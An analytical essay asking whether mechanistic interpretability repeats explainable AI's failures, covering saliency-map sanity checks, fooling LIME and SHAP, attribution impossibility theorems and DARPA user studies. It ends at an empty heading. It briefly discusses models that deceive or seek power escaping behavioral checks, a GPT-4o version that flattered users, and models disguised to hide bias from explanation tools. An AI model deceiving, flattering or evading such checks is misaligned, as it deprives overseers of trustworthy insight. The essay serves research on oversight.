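# Does mechanistic interpretability repeat the failures of explainable AI?

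## Explainable AI, mechanistic interpretability and the argument that compares them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of the internal computation that produces it. Both fields exist because engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so even the people who built a system usually cannot tell why it answers as it does.

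Explainable AI (XAI) in its present form dates from about 2013 and attracted much research over the following decade, but many of its explanations then failed simple tests. Mechanistic interpretability got its name in 2020 and has since grown into a movement, particularly among researchers who worry about dangerous AI. Skeptics think it is following the same course as XAI. Its defenders answer that the decisive difference is that their researchers intervene on causes inside the network and make claims that experiments can refute.

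### Networks and two ways of explaining them

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic. Its unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation for that input. ("Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces.) Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, so an image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with scores for "dog" or "truck". The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly, example by example, until the outputs are right often enough. Whatever the network has learned is in those weights and constants. Researchers can remove it by replacing them with new random numbers while keeping the layers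 and connections, which is an easy and informative experiment.

XAI mostly produces post-hoc explanations, which are made after training for models that weren't designed to be understood. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output, such as the dog's head in a photograph that the network labeled "dog". LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula that approximates the network's behavior near one input, then identifies which properties of the input carry the most weight in the formula. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change, such as the income at which a bank's model would have approved a person's loan.

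Explainable AI (XAI) was meant to let doctors, loan applicants and regulators check the reasons for a machine's decision before they relied on it. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a program under the XAI name. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook describe the goal more abstractly, as reducing opacity. In their account, a system is opaque to a person who lacks knowledge of the elements in it that matter for that person's purposes, and any information that removes some of this opacity can serve as an explanation. This definition is broad enough to cover mechanistic interpretability as well.

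Mechanistic interpretability set itself a harder task. Its early papers compared a trained network to a program that survives only in machine code, from which a patient engineer might recover readable source code. The main methods are these:

- Feature visualization synthesizes an image that drives a chosen neuron's activation as high as possible, to show what the neuron responds to.
- Researchers also collect the real inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and name the neuron after whatever those inputs have in common.
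- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, for instance whether a sentence is true.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary; the hope is that each item is a feature, a property of the input that the model represents.
- Ablation removes or neutralizes a component to see what changes, and activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test what it causes.
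- Steering alters activations while the model runs, in order to change what it does.

Researchers combine these tools to look for circuits, subsets of a network's components that carry out a particular task. Kästner and Crook discuss an early example, in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The team visualized the neurons in the first five layers and sorted them into families by what they seemed to respond to. Then they followed the weights backward from the curve detectors to see which earlier neurons fed them. They found that simple edge filters combine into detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine into the finished curve detectors. To check that the neurons weren't merely recognizing a few curved objects, the team tested them on natural images and on artificial curves of varying fill and color. Finally, one of them set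 the weights of a curve detector with the same structure by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters (the weights and constants set by training), and it can be described in a few English sentences.

The step from curves to safety is large, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that the aim is an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argued that watching a model from the outside isn't enough, because a deceptive model's outward behavior is misleading. He bet strongly that interpretability would achieve this aim within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.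 He also acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found some 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, and he guessed that even a small model has a billion or more. He conceded that even a complete catalog of features would leave a gap between theory and practical value.

### The argument as an induction

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott attacked this hope in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers. They give reasons of principle, discussed later, but their argument most relevant to XAI is an appeal to the track record, under the heading "High Investment, No Returns". Step by step, the skeptical argument runs as follows.

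1. The explanations of XAI looked convincing, and many of them failed simple controls.
2. People who had the explanations gained little from them in practice.
3. Mechanistic interpretability shares the traits that caused these failures.
4. So mechanistic interpretability will probably fail in the same way.

The premise about failed controls concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. As the AI Frontiers essay notes, some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Such maps can't show what the network has learned, because they look nearly the same when it has learned nothing. Mechanistic researchers don't dispute this. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's name, reports that Olah coined the term to separate the study of circuits from saliency methods, which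 were increasingly in doubt at the time.

The claim that practice gained little needs more qualification. Kästner and Crook credit LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better, and they also consider counterfactual explanations a success because these tell the subject of a decision what to change. Even if both historical premises were true without exception, they would describe only one family of methods. Extending the conclusion to another family requires showing that it shares the traits that caused the first to fail. The third premise therefore claims both that certain traits caused the failure of XAI and that mechanistic interpretability has those traits. Skeptics and defenders disagree about the second claim largely because they disagree about the first.

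One diagnosis of explainable AI's failures is that researchers evaluated their explanations too loosely. They judged them by eye, published the best-looking examples, and seldom asked whether a simpler method would have done as well or whether the explanations helped anyone do anything. If this diagnosis is right, mechanistic interpretability risks the same failures wherever its researchers have kept these habits, and they can avoid those failures by dropping the habits. The risk would differ for each piece of research.

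Hendrycks and Hiscott lean toward a more pessimistic diagnosis. They suggest that networks are too complex for any short explanation of them to be true, in which case better controls would only reveal the failure sooner. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph captured the model's behavior, they argue, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. A short explanation also leaves out exceptions, and the dangers are often in unusual cases. Meteorologists study the weather without following single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

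Kästner and Crook offer a third diagnosis, which leads to the opposite conclusion. They describe XAI as a divide-and-conquer strategy in which researchers build many separate tools, each for a particular kind of user and question, that never add up to an account of how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map could mark the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. If XAI failed because it never studied the network's organization, mechanistic interpretability corrects that failure.

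The CLIP case provides an explanation that a saliency map could not have given, but it is weaker evidence that looking inside the model was necessary. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the flaw, but they don't compare the neuron work with what a tester could find by deliberately looking for flaws, for example by putting sticky notes on objects.

### What the list of failures supports

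Choosing between these diagnoses requires looking closely at individual failures, as the five listed in the AI Frontiers essay show. Feature visualizations often look abstract and strange unless someone has picked out the good ones. Saliency maps stayed largely the same when a model's layers were randomized. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it seemed to detect something else. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months locating components of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that took part in one specific task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which contributed to DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give them lower priority.

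Saliency maps belong to XAI, but the other four entries come from attempts to look inside networks. If those four are failures, they count directly against such attempts. The essay therefore makes two arguments, one from the history of XAI and one from mechanistic interpretability's own record, and answering the first does not answer the second.

The five failures also differ in kind. A saliency map that ignores the learned weights explains nothing about them. The Chinchilla components did take part in the task, but the account of them was incomplete. A sparse autoencoder that loses to a simpler detector may still describe the model's activations correctly. Hendrycks and Hiscott rate the returns of the whole enterprise as "roughly nonexistent" without distinguishing between these kinds of failure. They also don't say how they chose the five examples, and by listing failures without counting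 successes they commit some of the same fault they criticize.

Interpretability research has had real but modest successes. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) lists several improvements to AI models that he traces to interpretability. In one example from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for attributing a network's output to parts of the image to develop a classifier that was then among the best in the world. This example complicates a simple version of the argument that compares the two fields, because the method resembles XAI much more than circuit analysis. Potts also cites the discovery of induction heads, which he says led to better designs for another type of network. Induction heads are components of language models that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, they help the model predict "B"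 after the next "A". However, Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include free-form tinkering with attention mechanisms, which makes it easier to find successes.

The curve circuit is a small counterexample to the claim that a network with many parameters can't be described briefly. Kästner and Crook generalize from cases like it. The same pattern can recur many times in a network, so its effective complexity is lower than the parameter count suggests, and a useful account needn't cover every weight. They add that researchers can measure and alter anything in a network at will, which no biologist can do with a brain. Potts argues that these systems should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and because they are closed and deterministic. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that humans already know how to program curve detection. That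 objection is fair, since one visual function in the first layers of an image classifier tells us little about whether there is a short description of what a language model does when it deceives someone. But their argument about compression still leaves open the possibility that one dangerous behavior has a simple cause, even if the model as a whole is irreducibly complicated.

They recommend replacing mechanistic work with representation engineering, a method developed by Hendrycks's own group. It looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and changes behavior by amplifying or suppressing those patterns. So even the field's sharpest critics still propose working with the model's internals, and whether their alternative counts as mechanistic depends on how "mechanistic" is defined.

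### One field or two

How mechanistic interpretability is defined affects how much the skeptic has to prove. If it is a recent branch of XAI, the failure of saliency maps is part of its own history, and the third premise needs little further support. If it is a separate science, the skeptic has to justify the comparison for each trait.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest means research that discovers causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. A broader technical use covers any research on a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to the work of a particular community, which formed around Olah's work and concerns about AI safety and for years published more on blogs and forums than in journals. The other now covers all interpretability research, because academics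 with no ties to that community have adopted its label, partly to gain students and grants, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

Their history partly supports each side. In 2020 machine learning mostly meant images and interpretability mostly meant saliency, so the study of circuits was a new departure and the new name marked a real difference. But in 2021 the group around Olah turned to language models, where academics were already using probes, studying single neurons and running causal experiments. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, also records that academics accused the newcomers of rediscovering their methods, while the newcomers held that they were after deeper and more detailed explanations. Activation patching, often thought of as the signature tool of mechanistic work, first appeared in the academic literature. One popular guide to the field classed the technique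 as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited for the technique as non-mechanistic. Saliency, which the name was meant to exclude, has also returned, as mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution (the calculation behind many saliency maps) as one of their tools.

Kästner and Crook treat mechanistic interpretability as a neglected research strategy within XAI, and they want the two to work together. Olah's team, for example, used visualization to find the curve circuit. *Position* (2026), which urges explainability research to put foundations before ad-hoc methods, also treats the two together, citing attacks on LIME alongside the negative results for sparse autoencoders. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability offers a kind of explanation distinct from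 both post-hoc accounts and models simple enough to understand by inspection.

Classifying mechanistic interpretability as XAI wouldn't make a well-tested circuit any less well tested, and renaming a method doesn't fix its flaws. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many early probing studies lacked proper baselines, and that some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They argue that part of this criticism also applies to sparse autoencoders, because finding a readable item in the activations doesn't yet show that the model uses it. The third premise needs this kind of continuity, which involves a specific technique and a specific omission.

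### The replies in principle

The most common defense of mechanistic interpretability is that its researchers test causes. In an ablation, they remove a component and record what happens, whereas a saliency map only suggests that some part of the input mattered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what causal tests add by giving three conditions, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a text being in French. First, the pattern must carry information about the property that a probe can read off; this is the only condition a probe establishes on its own. Second, the model must use that information, so that it does worse at its task when an experimenter removes it. Third, it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. If the experimenter copies in the activations from a French text while the model reads an English one,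 the model should begin to treat the English as French.

Intervening on a network is a real advance on asking whether a picture looks plausible, but it doesn't by itself distinguish mechanistic interpretability from explainable AI. LIME also intervenes, by altering the input many times and recording the network's outputs. Mechanistic work intervenes inside the network, between input and output, where it can in principle distinguish two computations that give the same answers, though researchers disagree about what any given intervention proves.

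Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a related reply about the content of the claims. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the network itself rather than the product built around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, gives the causal steps without gaps, and can turn out false. On this basis they distinguish two standards of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer, sᵢ, closely match the model's real activations, xᵢ. For example, one program might add numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up sums in a table. If both add correctly, an account of the first is behaviorally faithful to the second but wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think post-hoc explanations can be just-so stories that happen to fit the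 model's behavior on some range of inputs.

Much of the field may not meet this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation of how one small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) meets it, but they concede that other mechanistic explanations fit less well layer by layer and noticeably change the model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that an end-to-end causal standard would exclude most of the early work, including induction heads, and that few researchers still hold to a strict causal definition. The reply therefore gives skeptics a reason to exempt research that meets the standard, but it does not defend a readable feature that nobody has tested. The standard also assumes that humans can understand the concepts a network uses, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a conjecture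 and do not try to prove.

Some defenders would reject the second premise as irrelevant. Much of XAI set out to help people make decisions, such as a physician making a diagnosis, so it's fair to judge it by whether it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are interested in networks primarily as objects of science, with applications secondary. The defense seems right for research with that aim, and it changes which tests are relevant. A theory of a network should predict its behavior on new inputs, whether or not it helps a clinician. But Amodei promised a diagnostic instrument, and anyone who asks for funds, or for trust in a model, on the basis of that promise is obliged to show that the instrument works.

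Potts replies with historical examples. Researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, number theory looked useless until modern encryption, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) went from unfashionable to central in about a year, so he is wary of dismissing whole areas. His advice is sensible, but the examples are thin evidence for it because they leave out the fields that people dismissed correctly. XAI also had the opposite history, with plenty of enthusiasm and money early on, and the skeptic worries that mechanistic interpretability has both now.

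In August 2025, Potts conceded that he had no success story on safety. This concession carries more weight than his analogy because it goes against his own interest. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, the company diagnosed and fixed the fault without analyzing circuits. Potts said that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, still describes the step from understanding a model to making it safer as largely untested. It adds that different methods use measures of success that can't be compared.

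### Four questions for every case

The third premise may hold for some methods but not others, so general arguments won't settle whether it is true. One can instead ask the same questions about particular pieces of research from both fields.

1. Does the explanation change when the experimenter removes what the network learned? This is the randomized control: run the same analysis on a network, or with a tool, whose learned parts have been replaced by random values. An explanation that comes out the same was never about the learning. One that changes has cleared a low bar, since it could respond to the weights and still misdescribe them.

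2. Does it beat the simplest rival? The rival is called a baseline, and what it is depends on the job. For a detector of harmful requests it may be a linear probe, and for a synthetic picture of what a neuron responds to it may be a handful of ordinary photographs. Without one, a respectable score tells the reader little, because the task may have been easy.

3. Does it hold on examples that nobody selected? Cherry-picking means showing the examples that support a claim without saying how they were chosen or how typical they are. It needn't be dishonest. The BERT neuron fooled careful people because all their examples came from one dataset, and the result was an interpretability illusion, an explanation that looks right but does not reflect the model's computation. A random sample or a second dataset is the remedy. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about complexity, this is where even careful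 work should keep breaking down.

4. Does anyone do a task better with it? In XAI the usual test is a user study, an experiment that compares people who have the explanation with people who don't. For mechanistic work the task might instead be to predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar input, to correct one fault without causing others, or to find a flaw that somebody has hidden in it. A researcher who wants only to understand networks can fairly decline some of these tests, and should then leave the claim about safety out of the paper.

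## Saliency maps tested on networks with random weights

The randomized control became well known through research on saliency maps. The simplest saliency map is a gradient. It measures how fast the network's score S for one class, such as "dog", would change if someone changed each input number slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x = (∂S/∂x₁, ∂S/∂x₂, …, ∂S/∂xₙ)

For an image, each xᵢ is a pixel value, and the map shows pixels with large gradients as bright. A model with only two inputs might have the score S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The explanation is the gradient, which for this model is just the weights, (3, 0.5), so the score is six times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. If we replace the weights with random ones, say −1 and 2, the gradient becomes (−1, 2).

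Most image networks also contain ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers alone and turn negative ones into zero. Here is the example again with two ReLU neurons added:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), S = 2h₁ − 3h₂

At the input (2, 1) both neurons are active. Backpropagation finds the gradient by working backward from the score. The score rises by 2 for each unit of h₁ and falls by 3 for each unit of h₂. Since x₁ raises both neurons, its gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. Since x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂, its gradient is 2 + 3 = 5.

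Guided Backpropagation, a method from 2014, modifies backpropagation by setting to zero every negative value that reaches a ReLU on the backward pass. In the example, this removes the −3, leaves only the path through h₁, and changes the map to (2, 2). The map no longer shows that x₂ matters more than x₁, or that x₁ counts against the class. But plain gradients for a photograph of an animal are speckled and hard to read, while Guided Backpropagation produces something like a clean drawing of the animal.

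Suppose the last two weights were 0.5 and −4 instead of 2 and −3. The gradient changes to (−3.5, 4.5) and the guided map changes to (0.5, 0.5), which looks the same as (2, 2) once the software scales both to the same brightness. These numbers were chosen to illustrate the point, and weights with flipped signs would have changed the guided map too, but something similar happens in real networks.

### The 2018 experiments

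Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the weight test, they made a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random values, and made another map. They randomized the weights one block at a time, from the output layer downward, until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its map resembles that of a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how images relate to their labels.

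The main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and they randomized its weights in 17 steps. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and one that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays. They compared maps using the rank correlation of the pixels, with and without their signs, and two measures of visual similarity. They checked that unrelated random maps score close to zero on these measures.

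| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Drops negative values at each ReLU | Failed |
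| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |

In the weight test, the maps from the two methods that failed did not change on any network or dataset, no matter how much of the network was random. For the bone X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a completely random one. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation map did change, but it still marked most of the digit as important, and a casual viewer would probably have accepted it.

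The mixed results reveal more about how researchers had been choosing methods. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognizable after several blocks of the network had become random. The correlation that ignores signs also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So a person judging by eye would have approved a map whose positive and negative marks no longer had anything to do with the trained network.

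This fits the view that XAI's problem was loose evaluation. Four years passed between Guided Backpropagation and these tests, although the weight test needs no new data or training. Meanwhile, people preferred the method partly because its maps looked good, but the step that improves their appearance also discards information about the network.

### Why a map can survive

Earlier that year, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out what Guided Backpropagation does. They started with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and gave it random weights.

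1. Each filter multiplies the patch by its weights and adds up the result. The ReLU silences the filters that get a negative sum. The filters that remain all resemble the patch a little.
2. The plain gradient adds up the remaining filters, each multiplied by a random output weight. About half of those weights are negative, so the sum is noise.
3. Guided Backpropagation throws the negative ones out. Everything left has the same sign, and the average of many filters that each resemble the patch slightly is a faint copy of the patch.

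With enough filters, repeating this for every patch produces a guided map that is approximately the input image x. The result doesn't depend on the class, so the map is the same for "dog" and "truck".

A good copy of the image requires few filters because each covers so few pixels. For patches of three by three color pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters are enough. Recovery mostly fails without small filters. A network whose neurons each take input from the whole image recovered it less well with 70,000 neurons than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

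After training, the network's first filters respond to edges, so flat regions drop out and the copy looks more like a line drawing. The map still doesn't depend much on the class. Nie and colleagues used a trained network to compute maps for several randomly chosen classes on one photograph of a tabby cat, and the guided maps were nearly the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed, so nearly the same map would have to explain both labels.

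Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which requires no training and does not use the network. Some of the maps looked strikingly like that output. Most people expect the evidence for "bird" to be in the bird's outline, so they are inclined to read a highlighted outline as the reason for the network's answer.

### The dispute over the test

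Several researchers have since objected to the test itself. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, showed that the method passes the weight test if one keeps the signs of its attributions. The signed correlations in the original paper also support this, so the disagreement seems to me to be more about how to display the maps than about what they contain.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images skewed the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so any sensible map will mark it, and a random network's map may mark it too through no fault of the method. They built tasks where what the map should mark is known and isn't simply "the object in the picture". In one, the network had to identify which shape had been added to a digit. In another, they put two photographs side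 by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, the maps of trained and random networks differed clearly for both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients, and both methods marked the correct object.

So it is too strong to say that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But I don't think this helps someone with an ordinary photograph of one object in the middle. If an untrained network would give the same map, the highlighted object is no evidence of what the network learned, even if the map happens to be right. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute the underlying principle either. They worry that the test, properly done, is too easy to pass.

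The objections of Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, are more technical:

- Noise does extremely well on the test. The usual similarity measure is lowest when two maps have nothing to do with each other, and pure noise has nothing to do with anything. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of why they passed so easily.
- Randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for a while. If those layers ignore the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both times.
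- Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomizing one layer of such a network barely affected its output, and then the explanation shouldn't change much either.

They also ran a different test, in which they blurred the regions that a map ranks highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network in shares, both clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Five of the six authors helped invent LRP, though that doesn't affect the mathematics. I'm less sure what the blurring result means, because blurring does the most damage where there is fine detail, which is also what an edge-like map highlights. Their main comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline, a plain edge detector.

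These objections don't overturn the maps' failures on ordinary photographs. The point about intact lower layers doesn't apply once the whole network is random, and the guided map persisted even then, as the theory predicts. The point about noise is a reason to distrust only some of the passes. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the test as a yes-or-no check. They object to using its scores to rank the methods that pass, and they seem to be right about that.

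Researchers who propose new methods now often run the check on their own work. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which attributes a decision to wavelets (small wave-shaped components of a signal) rather than to pixels, reports that its maps change markedly as the network's weights are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for a more recent type of image network, and takes the result to suggest that the marked regions are what the model sees. That inference goes too far, because a map of random noise would also have passed. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed the check on a synthetic dataset, which is roughly what Yona and Greenfeld would expect.

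Methods from outside XAI have also failed this control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper collects cases where saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and some causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends comparing findings with those from the same analysis of a randomized network, which it describes as a low bar.

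### LIME, SHAP and a hidden bias

The weight test covers methods that use the inside of the network. LIME and SHAP only need its answers to altered versions x′ of an input x. Both fit a linear formula g to the model f by minimizing

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here π gives more weight to versions close to x, and Ω penalizes complicated formulas. The weights in g are the explanation. SHAP differs mainly in taking its π and Ω from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players.

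Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tried to build discriminatory models whose bias these methods would not detect. One model used the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and predicted reoffending purely from whether the defendant was African American. Others used race in data on crime in US communities and gender in data on German loan applicants. The paper reports that, once the models were disguised, standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag race or gender as important in any test case. The disguise exploited the fact that both methods explain a model using its outputs on artificial inputs, which can differ from its outputs for real people.

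The result depends on someone deliberately hiding a bias, so it doesn't show how often LIME misses a bias that nobody tried to hide. But regulators and loan applicants were supposed to be among the main users of such explanations, and the company they are checking may well have a motive to deceive them. Work on defenses has continued, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

### What attribution can't guarantee

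Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that there is a problem even when everybody is honest. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs (for Integrated Gradients usually a single blank input).
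- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.

These properties were a selling point, but they can mislead. For example, suppose two lending models use only income, and each gives an applicant a score of 0.6 and has an average score of 0.4. Because income is the only feature, completeness forces its attribution to be +0.2 in both models. But near her income, the score could rise with income in one model and fall in the other, so she can't tell from the attribution whether earning more would help.

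The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a user wants to know from the attribution whether the model behaves in a certain way near an input. Sensitivity is the probability that the user detects the behavior when it's there, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it isn't, each taken for the least favorable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what one gets by flipping a coin. There are two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the reference data must lie outside the neighborhood in question. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple, piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, and linear models don't.

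The worst case over all possible networks may be far from the networks people train, so experiments on trained networks matter. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance on both. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. All the methods were near chance on images, but each feature there was a single pixel, which hardly anyone needs to know about.

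In one published study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values (which SHAP approximates) that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that we should expect a linear summary to fail to capture a very nonlinear model. It claims that attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring features in groups can avoid this. I agree that the theorem is less surprising than it sounds, but people were drawing the conclusions it rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple alternative, which is deciding exactly what you want to know, changing the input accordingly, and running the model many times. An attribution method has to beat that baseline, at least for questions about what the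 model would do if the input were different.

### The source tag in the horse photographs

Attribution has had real successes, and the best known is about horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that a classifier recognized horses partly by a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. The images belonged to PASCAL VOC, a widely used recognition contest whose organizers had collected them automatically from Flickr. Horse pictures there very often carried a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organizers nor the participants noticed for many years, although a saliency map can reveal the problem from a single test image. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was really reading people's faces.)

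*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a different network on the contest's 2007 images, applied a variant of LRP, and again found high relevance on the watermark.

This is a clear exception to the claim that XAI gave people nothing they could use. Test accuracy couldn't have exposed the flaw, because the test photographs had the same tags. An edge detector would have marked the lettering, but also the horse and the fence, so it would have given no reason to single out the text. The map only had to make someone suspicious of a corner of the image, which didn't require accuracy at every pixel, and they could easily check by covering the tag and running the classifier again. But this is one discovery, reported by people who develop these methods, and it doesn't show how many such flaws the maps miss. To measure that, researchers have to plant the flaws themselves.

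## Experiments on people who were given explanations

The researchers who found the horse tags knew how to read a saliency map and could easily check what they inferred from it. Most of the people XAI was meant to help, such as doctors and loan applicants, can do neither. User studies test whether explanations help them.

### DARPA's program and its findings about users

DARPA planned from the outset to test explanations on people. Its XAI program started in May 2017 with 11 teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* dates the program to 2017–2021. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) described two kinds of user: an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle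 on a mission. Both were supposed to develop "appropriate" trust, relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient but inadequate, because what matters is how an explanation helps a person. The program therefore measured how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system (for instance, whether they could predict what it would do), how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. The plan compared people who got explanations with three other groups: one used the same system without explanations, one got partial explanations, and a control group used a state-of-the-art system that couldn't explain itself. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. So some people in XAI did think to test explanations on users, whatever most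 researchers in the field were doing.

Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing from July 2021, put the total number of participants at 12,700. Research staff guided 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the rest worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. His main conclusions about users were these:

- They prefer systems that explain their decisions.
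- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people do worse.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and particularly in unusual cases.

The briefing gives no effect sizes for these conclusions and attributes them to a May 2019 report on the program's first phase, so it isn't clear how much of the later research they reflect. The claim about errors matters most, because an explanation that exposes a system's mistakes would do what XAI was meant to do. Two large experiments outside the program mostly found the opposite.

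### Seeing the whole model and missing its mistakes

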